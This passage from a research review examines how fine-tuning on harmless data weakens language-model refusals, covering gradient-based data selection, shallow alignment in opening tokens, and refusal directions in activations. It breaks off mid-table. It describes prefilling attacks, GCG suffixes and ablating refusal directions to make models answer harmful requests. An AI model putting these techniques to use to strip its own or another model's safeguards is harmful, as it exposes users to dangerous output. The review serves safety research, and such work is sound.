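Short answers can't be the whole explanation, because the adjusted score favoured longer answers and the examples it selected were even more damaging. But the adjustment didn't hold length constant, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples with larger gradients are more damaging when their answers are equally long.

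### Gradient size and reversion

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested gradient size on larger selections. They ranked Dolly's 15,000 examples by gradient length, then trained two models on 3,000 examples drawn from the top of the ranking, from the middle or at random. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the models' responses to AdvBench.

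| Training data | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middle 20% by gradient size | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random 20% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Highest 20% by gradient size | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The pattern also held for examples with the smallest gradients. In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues used LoRA to train three models on four datasets in turn. Attack success rates were 3.0% to 13.3% when they selected the examples with the smallest gradients, compared with 6.0% to 18.3% for medium gradients. The models' average task performance was also 0.8 to 1.9 points lower, so some of the extra safety may have come from learning less.

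Answer length and gradient size are again hard to separate. Among 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 54.6 in the middle group, and 201.7 in the group with the smallest. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. Bach and colleagues call these format mismatches, in which the model would have written a long response but the training answer is short. Filtering by gradient size may therefore work largely by removing short answers.

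The researchers argue that the damage depends on which examples a model sees and not just on large gradients, because limiting gradient size, known as clipping, helped only a little. In the four-dataset experiment, clipping lowered the rate for Qwen from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting medium-gradient examples lowered it to 10.2%. But large gradients could still be responsible for much of the damage, because clipping usually shrinks the combined gradient of a whole batch, so the examples with the largest gradients still dominate its direction. The experiment also used a version of Adam, which largely cancels out a uniform change in gradient size.

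Bach and colleagues suggest that large gradients occur where safety training changed the model's behaviour most, and that training on those examples reverses the changes. To test this, they used KL divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model's output probabilities were from those of two reference models.

Large-gradient examples moved Llama further towards its pre-trained behaviour than medium-gradient ones did, though it stayed much closer to the safety-trained model. Its distance from the pre-trained model was 0.51 after training on large-gradient examples and 0.68 after training on medium-gradient ones. Its distances from the safety-trained model were 0.14 and 0.06, respectively. For Qwen, the corresponding distances were 0.14 and 0.18 from the pre-trained model, and 0.25 and 0.17 from the safety-trained model.

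These figures are consistent with reversion, but they don't show that it caused the loss of refusals. Training on terse answers could undo a chat model's habit of writing long, polite responses and bring its probabilities closer to the pre-trained model's, whether or not it also weakened the model's refusals.

A second test compared the gradients of 500 examples with the direction in weight space that leads back to the pre-trained model. In each part of the network, it used only the 1,000 weights that safety and chat training had changed most. In some parts of the last layer, larger gradients tended to align more closely with this direction. The correlation was 0.41 in one of Qwen's attention matrices and 0.18 in Llama's feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately. The middle layers showed no effect.

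The pattern is weaker than even these modest correlations suggest. In Llama's feed-forward block, the average cosine was 0.104 for examples with large gradients and 0.102 for those with medium ones. For all the weights in Llama's last layer combined, the correlation was −0.05 and not statistically significant.

The sign of the cosine is also a problem. Bach and colleagues' formula uses the gradient itself, but training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If they computed the cosine as written, a positive value means that training on the example moves those weights away from the pre-trained model, which would count against reversion. The formula may contain a sign error, so the result is too uncertain to count for or against reversion.

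### Similarity among the examples and to the safety data

Damage may also depend on how similar the training examples are to one another. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the model's internal representations and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of list requests. On HEx-PHI, 56.3% of the model's responses were harmful, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples whose representations best matched harmful data. With Dolly, the harmful share was 68.7% after training on a cluster and 52.3% after training on the best matches.

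Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a uniform training set makes the model fit a narrow kind of data and lose its earlier training. Similar examples also tend to have similar gradients, which add up, while the gradients of varied examples partly cancel. Uniformity may therefore confound the experiments on overlap scores, because examples that all match the same anchor are likely to resemble one another more than random examples do. However, the Alpaca cluster consisted of lists, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of uniformity from that of list format.

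The main part of the study examined safety training. Companies rarely release their safety-training data, so Hsiung and colleagues trained their own chat models from the pre-trained versions of Llama-2. They trained each model on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be similar or dissimilar to the data they would use for later fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

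In all eight comparisons, covering two model sizes, two amounts of safety data and two later datasets, the models with dissimilar safety data produced fewer harmful responses after fine-tuning. The gaps ranged from 3.0 percentage points to 10.3 for a 13B model fine-tuned on SAMSum, which gave harmful responses 80.3% of the time with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. But the 13B models with similar safety data were already less safe before fine-tuning, averaging 16.7% harmful responses against 10.3% for those with dissimilar data. The 7B models started almost level, so their gaps of 3.0 to 7.3 points are better evidence of the effect of similarity.

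This study measured representations, so it doesn't directly test gradient overlap, but it suggests that the harm a dataset does depends partly on how the model learned to refuse. The linear-layer formula may explain why. If a harmless example produces activations like those in the safety data but needs the opposite correction, its gradient overlaps negatively with the gradients of refusals. Training on it would then make refusals less likely, and the safe anchor would give it a higher score.

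### Removing high-scoring examples

If high-scoring examples cause damage, removing them should make a model safer. Reddy and colleagues tried this on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers, removed the 20% of examples that matched best, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. To reduce computation, they calculated gradients only for the last four layers of a small Qwen model.

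They tested safety with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Two-anchor filter | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
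| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a relative reduction of up to 22%. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu also reduced the success rate of a second attack, which approaches a harmful subject over several turns of conversation, by 3.0 to 6.7 points. The models' rates of refusing harmless requests fell slightly in three cases and rose by 1.6 points in the fourth, so they didn't become safer simply by refusing everything.

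Because the attacks are designed to overcome refusals, these results aren't directly comparable with the share of plain harmful requests that a model answers. Tulu 3 also contains safety training data, so the results reflect both learning to refuse and losing refusals. The experiment is still important evidence because the filter worked within a large, varied dataset and across several model families.

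This result also conflicts with the original experiment, in which He and colleagues found the two-anchor filter essential. SafeTulu worked with only harmful references, and the two-anchor filter made little difference. The experiments differed in many ways, including the number of anchors, the part of the answer used for gradients and how safe answers were chosen. He and colleagues' safe anchor contained many stock refusals, while Reddy and colleagues took safe answers from an existing dataset that compares safer and less safe responses. The comparison therefore doesn't show which difference mattered.

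Removing more data didn't always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG success rate fell steadily as the filter removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the data, then rose to 39.0% when it removed 40%. The filter may have started to remove examples that support safety. Even at 20%, it removed 41% of WildGuardMix, a safety training dataset.

Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in the removed examples. Among some maths problems, the filter tended to remove those in which a program had failed with an error message. In other data, it tended to remove simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. They suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, but they haven't tested whether any of these features causes damage.

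Another experiment tested whether gradients can link harmless-looking data to harm in an unrelated area. Training a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 insecure code samples and 6,000 similar secure ones with the harmful answers of models trained on the insecure code. They used AUC to measure how well the score separated the two sets. AUC is the probability that a random insecure sample scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing would give 0.5.

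In models that had already trained on the insecure code, the score separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. Before that training, the AUCs were 0.552 and 0.431, so the score could not reliably have warned of the problem in advance. The fine-tuned models were also likely to write both insecure code and harmful answers, which might make the gradients of the two similar for reasons unrelated to harm. When the researchers scored the code with the fine-tuned Qwen model but used Mistral's harmful answers as the reference, the AUC dropped to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

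### Learning rate and batch size

The amount of damage also depends on the training settings. Guan and colleagues found that harm increased with the learning rate before levelling off, and that small batches did the most damage. In He and colleagues' experiments, high-scoring GSM8K examples did much less damage with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20. Their main results use batches of 20, a setting in which selection has a large effect. The same examples might do much less harm with larger batches or a lower learning rate.

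The choice of examples doesn't always matter much. Guo and colleagues found that random examples, those ranked highest by gradient and those ranked lowest all weakened refusals by similar amounts, so refusals can weaken severely without high overlap.

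## Measurements at the output: refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Data-selection experiments can identify damaging examples without showing what those examples change in the model. The easiest changes to measure are in the output, where researchers can compare the probabilities that two models give to each token. These comparisons show that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and that fine-tuning also changes those tokens most, even when the data is harmless. There is good evidence that these changes weaken refusals when the data is harmful, but much less evidence that they do when it is ordinary and harmless.

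### Where safety training changes the output

Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". They use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that does little more than teach a model to start a refusal.

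To measure how far into a response the effects of safety training reach, they compared each chat model with its pre-trained base model. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request, ran both models over these answers, and calculated the KL divergence at each position *k*:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

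The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models make the same prediction. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, and the aligned model gave one a probability of 0.9 while the base model gave it 0.1, the divergence would be about 1.8.

In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the response and 0.5 later on. So safety training also changes later predictions, but much less.

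If predictions for later tokens have barely changed, a chat model that gets past the opening should continue much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with 40. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training therefore only has to make the model start a refusal, since the base model can already continue one.

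### Why safety training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues suggest that neither stage of safety training pushes the model to learn more than how to begin a refusal. In supervised training, the model imitates responses written by people, who don't normally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses. Once the model reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never goes on to write a harmful answer, so training rarely has one to penalise.

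Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn a similar idea into a theorem. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a model's tendency to carry on in the way a response has begun. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that after some position in the response, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. After "I cannot fulfill your", for instance, "request" is nearly certain.
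2. When a model is nearly certain, changing its logits hardly changes its probabilities. With two possible tokens, the rate of change is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. For a whole vocabulary, the combined size of these rates is below √(2ε).
3. The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the gradient of the logits is never larger than some constant *C*, the gradient of the probabilities at late positions is below *C*√(2ε). The early positions, where the model is less certain, therefore dominate the first training step.
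4. Because that step barely changes the late predictions, the same argument applies to the next step with a slightly larger ε. If the learning rate is low enough for the number of steps, the late predictions end up close to the base model's.

The theorem covers supervised training and direct preference optimisation, but its first assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and treat it as a softer form of the assumption. But when ε is 0.5, the limit in step 3 is *C*, which restricts nothing. The theorem also applies only to training that moves the weights a short distance, because the permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of steps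 grows. It explains why shallow alignment is likely but doesn't prove that real models must end up with it.

Other training methods produce deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference optimisation with a staged version and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. With the staged version, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

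Because of this consistency, a response can also go wrong after its opening. Lyu and colleagues cut off refusals at random points, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT, sometimes after a long stretch of refusal. In normal use, however, nobody inserts text into a response, so whether the model refuses depends largely on the opening.

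Bach and colleagues instead attribute shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens along the response. They argue from the structure of the loss that later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradients, and that early tokens affect every later prediction and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss. The dilution claim is questionable for transformers, because attention connects each position directly to all earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the signal fading with distance, since late gradients are small wherever the model is already confident.

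As evidence of incomplete learning, Bach and colleagues count base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful requests with a harmful opening, they found about 45 such tokens at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. These counts are hard to interpret because each model's probabilities add up to one, so the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two models differ. A high count may only show that safety training changed the token probabilities a lot at that position.

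Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. Safety and chat training therefore seem to change a model's style as well as its willingness to answer, which may help explain why harmless data in a different format can affect refusals.

### What fine-tuning changes first

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and tracked the loss and the size of the gradient at each token position. Both were much larger for the first few tokens, because the model was likely to begin with a refusal. The fine-tuned model's predictions also differed most from the original model's at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

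They then fine-tuned the same model on two harmless datasets, SAMSum, which asks for summaries, and SQL Create Context, which asks for database queries. The gradients were again largest for the first few tokens, but for a different reason. Llama-2-7B-Chat strongly tends to start ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in these datasets start with the summary or query itself, so the model gives their first tokens a low probability.

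After ten steps, the attack success rate was 22.1% for SAMSum and 13.6% for SQL. After more than 600 steps, it was 25.5% and 14.9%. Most of the damage happened at the start of training, which may help explain why overlap scores work even though researchers compute them at the starting weights. On these datasets, at least, a score wouldn't need to reflect the effects of hundreds of later steps.

Qi and colleagues hypothesize that large updates to how a model begins ordinary answers also disrupt how it begins refusals. The timing supports this only indirectly, because everything else in the model also changes fastest at the start of fine-tuning. They used a version of Adam, so large gradients on the opening tokens would affect the direction of each step more than its length.

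### Restraining the opening tokens

If changes to the opening cause the damage, limiting them should protect refusals. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that reduces the pressure on a token as its probability rises above the original model's. Let $r_t$ be the token's current probability divided by its original probability. Their objective multiplies the token's usual gradient by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

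where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restraint at position *t*. At the start of training, $r_t$ is 1 and so is the weight. Once the token has become ten times more likely, the weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2, but 0.89 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also used warm-up, which means that the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps.

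With this method, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples fell from 88.9% to 4.6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 81.6% to 1.9% in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. The rate also fell after training on harmless data in Llama, which still learned the tasks nearly as well. Its summary quality score on SAMSum was 50.1, against 51.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, though the drop in GSM8K accuracy was larger, from 41.7% to 37.4%. In Gemma, the method had little room to improve safety on harmless data, because ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate below 3%.

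A further experiment separated the restraint from the warm-up. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5%.

| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Restrained | Restrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
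| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the restraint, which is true for harmful examples, where warm-up alone did nothing. But for SAMSum, warm-up provided nearly all the protection and the restraint alone provided almost none. For SQL, either one was enough. Restraining the opening more than the rest also made little difference on harmless data. With the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, the rates were 3.9% for SAMSum and 3.3% for SQL.

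Warm-up's success fits the finding that most damage happens in the first few training steps. But warm-up shrinks those steps for every token, so its success doesn't show that the opening tokens were responsible. Warm-up may simply prevent large, poorly directed early updates.

Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen the alignment by training Llama on 256 harmful requests, half the time adding the start of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway through. After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, the rate of harmful answers was 2.1% instead of 23.4%, and after fine-tuning on SQL it was 3.8% instead of 15.4%. This suggests that deeper alignment protects refusals, but the model had also received extra training on plain refusals. A fair comparison would need a second model with the same amount of extra training but no interrupted answers.

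### Which tokens carry a refusal

Refusals may depend on particular words as well as on position. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for "safety tokens" by comparing the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They had the chat model respond to harmful requests, then averaged how much more probability it gave each token than the base model did. The ten tokens with the largest differences include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "assistant", but also a comma, "or" and "but". *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead uses the term for the markers that open the assistant's turn, where the model's internal state indicates whether the text is harmful.

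Wang, Shi and colleagues then changed the probabilities of the top 50 safety tokens while Qwen2.5-7B was writing. Adding 5 to these tokens' logits lowered the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas doing the same to random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised it only to 41.5%. Making these tokens likely is enough to prevent most harmful answers, but the model can often avoid such answers without them. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by almost 150, so some of the apparently safe responses may have been incoherent.

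The researchers also held these probabilities close to the original model's during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.5% after fine-tuning with their full method. Accuracy on the news task was almost unchanged.

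Holding the safety tokens steady accounted for only a small part of this improvement. Restraining the whole vocabulary gave a rate of 73.0%, and restraining only the 50 safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens brought it down to 51.5%. The largest fall, to 10.5%, came from making the reference probabilities depend partly on the response without the request. The final adjustment raised the rate slightly on this test but lowered it on another.

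Results from the same study suggest that Qi and colleagues' restraint may not work widely. When Qwen was fine-tuned with the restraint on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, its HarmBench rate was 80.0% and its maths accuracy did not improve. On purely harmless AG News data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%, which is too small an increase to test whether protecting safety tokens prevents damage from harmless data.

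### What the opening contributes to the score

These measurements help explain why He and colleagues got good results from the first ten tokens of each answer. If the model's largest errors come at the start of an answer, much of the useful gradient comes from there too, including any overlap between the gradients of list answers and harmful answers that both start with "1."

Reddy and colleagues' success with full-document scores doesn't rule this out, because a full-document gradient includes the opening. But long documents also contain hundreds of later tokens, many of which the model is uncertain about, and their combined gradient could outweigh the opening's. Computing the scores without the first ten tokens would help separate these possibilities. If the scores still identified damaging examples, they would have to depend on something beyond the opening.

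### Training a model to answer what it would refuse

If harmless data weakens refusals by training against them, the most damaging examples should be harmless requests that the model would have refused. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested this by rewriting the requests in 100 harmless Alpaca examples while leaving the answers unchanged. They used a search that favoured wordings likely to elicit "I can't fulfill that request." One rewritten request asked about the differences between "two malicious computer programs", and its original answer explained how viruses differ from worms.

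Each request was written in four versions, increasingly likely to trigger a refusal, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on each set for 250 steps. A Gemini model then rated the harm in Llama's responses to AdvBench on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Requests refused before training | Loss on the refusal sentence | Average harm rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| 18% | 0.89 | 1.62 |
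| 49% | 0.58 | 1.72 |
| 88% | 0.26 | 2.03 |

Training on the original requests gave a rating of 1.00, about the same as before fine-tuning. All four sets have the same answers, so neither the length nor the format of the answers can explain the differences. This is the most direct evidence that training against refusals on harmless requests can weaken refusals of harmful ones. But the evidence comes from a single run per set, and the relationship is uneven, with more than half of the total rise occurring between 6% and 18%.

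The rewriting may also have made the requests stranger or a worse match for their answers. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, simple paraphrasing led to a harm rating of 1.27, compared with 2.47 for the refusal-seeking rewrites and 1.04 for the original requests. Rewriting alone therefore has a much smaller effect, though the paraphrases may have been less odd than the refusal-seeking rewrites.

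Fine-tuning on requests that a model initially refuses doesn't always weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues inserted alarming keywords into harmless requests and again kept the original answers. With four keywords scattered through each request, the model refused 91% of the requests before training and answered 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench afterwards, as judged by keyword matching. With the same four keywords at the end of each request, it refused 94% before training but answered only 5% of AdvBench afterwards. When the keywords are always in the same place, the model can learn to ignore that part of the request while keeping its other refusals intact.

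Overlap scores rate each example separately, but whether such a shortcut exists depends on the whole dataset. The study doesn't report overlap scores for the two keyword sets, so it is unclear whether the scores would have distinguished them.

The researchers compared how different kinds of training changed the value matrices in each layer's attention. After 25 steps, the changes from refusal-seeking requests had cosine similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 with those from two harmful datasets, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for the original requests with the same answers. Training against refusals therefore made the weight changes only slightly more similar to those from harmful data. When the researchers kept only the 5% of weights that differed most between the two harmless runs, the gap widened to 0.13 versus 0.04 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 versus 0.20 for the other. These changes accumulated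 over 25 steps, so the gradients at the starting weights may have differed more or less.

### An unresolved control

If the direction of training matters, the same rewritten requests should do no damage when their answers are refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 requests. When every answer was the same refusal, the trained model answered no AdvBench requests, but it also refused all 200 harmless requests in a separate test. When the answers were 154 different refusals, it again answered no AdvBench requests and refused 66.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 3.0% before training.

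The researchers describe the control as unresolved because a model that refuses nearly everything will pass any safety test. The training answers also differed in variety, with 1,000 distinct helpful answers but only one or 154 distinct refusals. A better control would use equally varied refusals and check that the model still answers ordinary requests.

### Whether ordinary requests can exert this pressure

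Most fine-tuning data contains few requests that a model would refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 2% of the 100 high-overlap Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected. Training on those examples still produced an AdvBench harm rating of 1.59, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data and 2.82 for 1,000 refusal-seeking requests. The high-overlap examples also did more damage than ordinary data on two other tests, but the differences were small or inconsistent in the other two models. He and colleagues selected the examples using Llama-2, which may have weakened their effect.

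The occasional refused request probably doesn't explain this damage. When refusal-seeking examples made up 10% of a 1,000-example training set, the harm rating for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was only 1.33. The rating stayed below 1.5 until these examples made up more than 70% of the set.

First-token probabilities suggest that a model that answers ordinary requests is unlikely to have been close to refusing them. Wang, Hu and colleagues examined 658 original Alpaca requests whose rewritten versions had not triggered a refusal. The typical probability that the model would begin its response with "I" was about 1 in 110,000 for the original requests, compared with 1 in 4 for the rewritten ones. "I" can begin many kinds of response, so refusals starting with it must be rarer still, and training on ordinary requests therefore has almost no refusal probability to remove.

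Ordinary data must therefore affect refusals mostly indirectly, if at all, as in the three-token example, where making "1." more likely took probability away from the refusal. This can happen even if the model never refuses the harmless request, as long as its internal states after the harmless and harmful requests are similar enough for the change to carry over.

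## Measurements in the activations: the refusal direction and the compliance direction

Researchers can examine a model's internal states by recording its residual stream while it processes a request. They have found directions in the residual stream that control whether the model refuses. After benign fine-tuning, models seem to still detect harmful requests but to be more likely to comply with them. It is unknown how much of the gradient overlap between harmless and harmful examples involves these directions.

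### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream in every layer, at the formatting tokens between the end of the request and the start of the response. For each layer and position, they subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

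$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the residual stream vector for request *x*, and *H* and *B* are the sets of harmful and harmless requests. If each vector had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0). Dividing this difference by its length, 4, would give the unit vector (1, 0).

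This procedure produces many candidates, so Arditi and colleagues tested each one on a further 64 requests. They chose the vector that best suppressed refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it, while changing little else. To remove a unit direction *r*, they replaced each residual stream vector *h* with

$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r$$

at every layer and token position. In the two-number example, (5, 1) becomes (0, 1).

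The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the refusal direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers instead. Adding it in a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction helps control refusal.

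Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Removal was less effective when Llama-2-7B-Chat had its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions: the attack success rate on HarmBench was 22.6% with the prompt and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for a Qwen model of the same size.

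The same result is possible without touching the activations. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the direction is equivalent to editing every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W$$

Fine-tuning could therefore weaken refusals by changing how strongly these matrices write along *r*. It is less clear what the direction represents, because the two sets of requests differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger".

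### More than one direction

A single direction doesn't account for every refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction lowered a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that simple steering along a refusal direction works less well when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for further directions. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A third term in the objective discouraged other changes. They then extended the search to cones, each containing every combination, with non-negative weights, of several perpendicular vectors. In all the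 Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions controlled refusal, although larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly.

When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also pointed less strongly along another direction perpendicular to it. This can happen because the layers in between are non-linear and can turn a change in one direction into a change in another. The researchers therefore looked for refusal directions where removing one left the activations along the others almost unchanged in every layer. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of them together suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the difference between the averages.

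That is good evidence for more than one refusal mechanism, although they optimised every direction on the same target answers, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) splits refusal directions into a common part and a perpendicular remainder, and also cautions that the remainder may not be an independent mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for different categories of request. It treats its steering tests as evidence that the directions are relevant to refusal, but not that they causally mediate it.

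### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal, which Arditi and colleagues' comparison combines. They looked at harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the last formatting token before the response, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the request's last token, and found that adding it to the activations for harmless requests also caused refusals.

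To test whether the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction do different things, researchers took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model could answer "Certainly" or "No", and it normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers interpret the second result as evidence that the model's judgement of harm had not changed.

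The second result is ambiguous, because the refusal direction might make negative words such as "No" more likely. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function, and that it seems to work shallowly, by making refusal tokens more likely.

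Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness. The same may be true of benign fine-tuning. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal.

### How one training step changes the refusal projection

The following algebra is original to this report. It combines the earlier formula for a linear layer's gradient with the definition of a projection.

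Take a matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, and a single token position where a harmless training example has input activation *a* and output error *d*. One step with learning rate η changes the matrix by $-\eta\, d\,a^\top$. For a harmful prompt with input activation *a′*, the layer's output then changes by

$$\Delta W\,a' = -\eta\,d\,(a\cdot a')$$

The refusal projection is the component of the residual stream along the unit direction *r*. The change in the layer's contribution to it is

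$$-\eta\,(r\cdot d)(a\cdot a')$$

If *r*·*d* is positive, a larger refusal component would raise the loss on the harmless example, so training lowers that component. The same update also lowers the refusal component on the harmful prompt, in proportion to the similarity of the two activations.

Now let *d′* be the error for a harmful answer to that prompt. The gradient overlap is (*d*·*d′*)(*a*·*a′*), which splits into two parts:

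$$(d\cdot d')(a\cdot a') = (r\cdot d)(r\cdot d')(a\cdot a') + (d_\perp\cdot d'_\perp)(a\cdot a')$$

The first part lies along the refusal direction, and the second is a remainder from the errors' perpendicular components, $d_\perp$ and $d'_\perp$.

Two examples with the same overlap can divide it very differently. Let *r* be (1, 0), *d′* be (0.9, −0.3) and the activation similarity be 0.5. The last row of the table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

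| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
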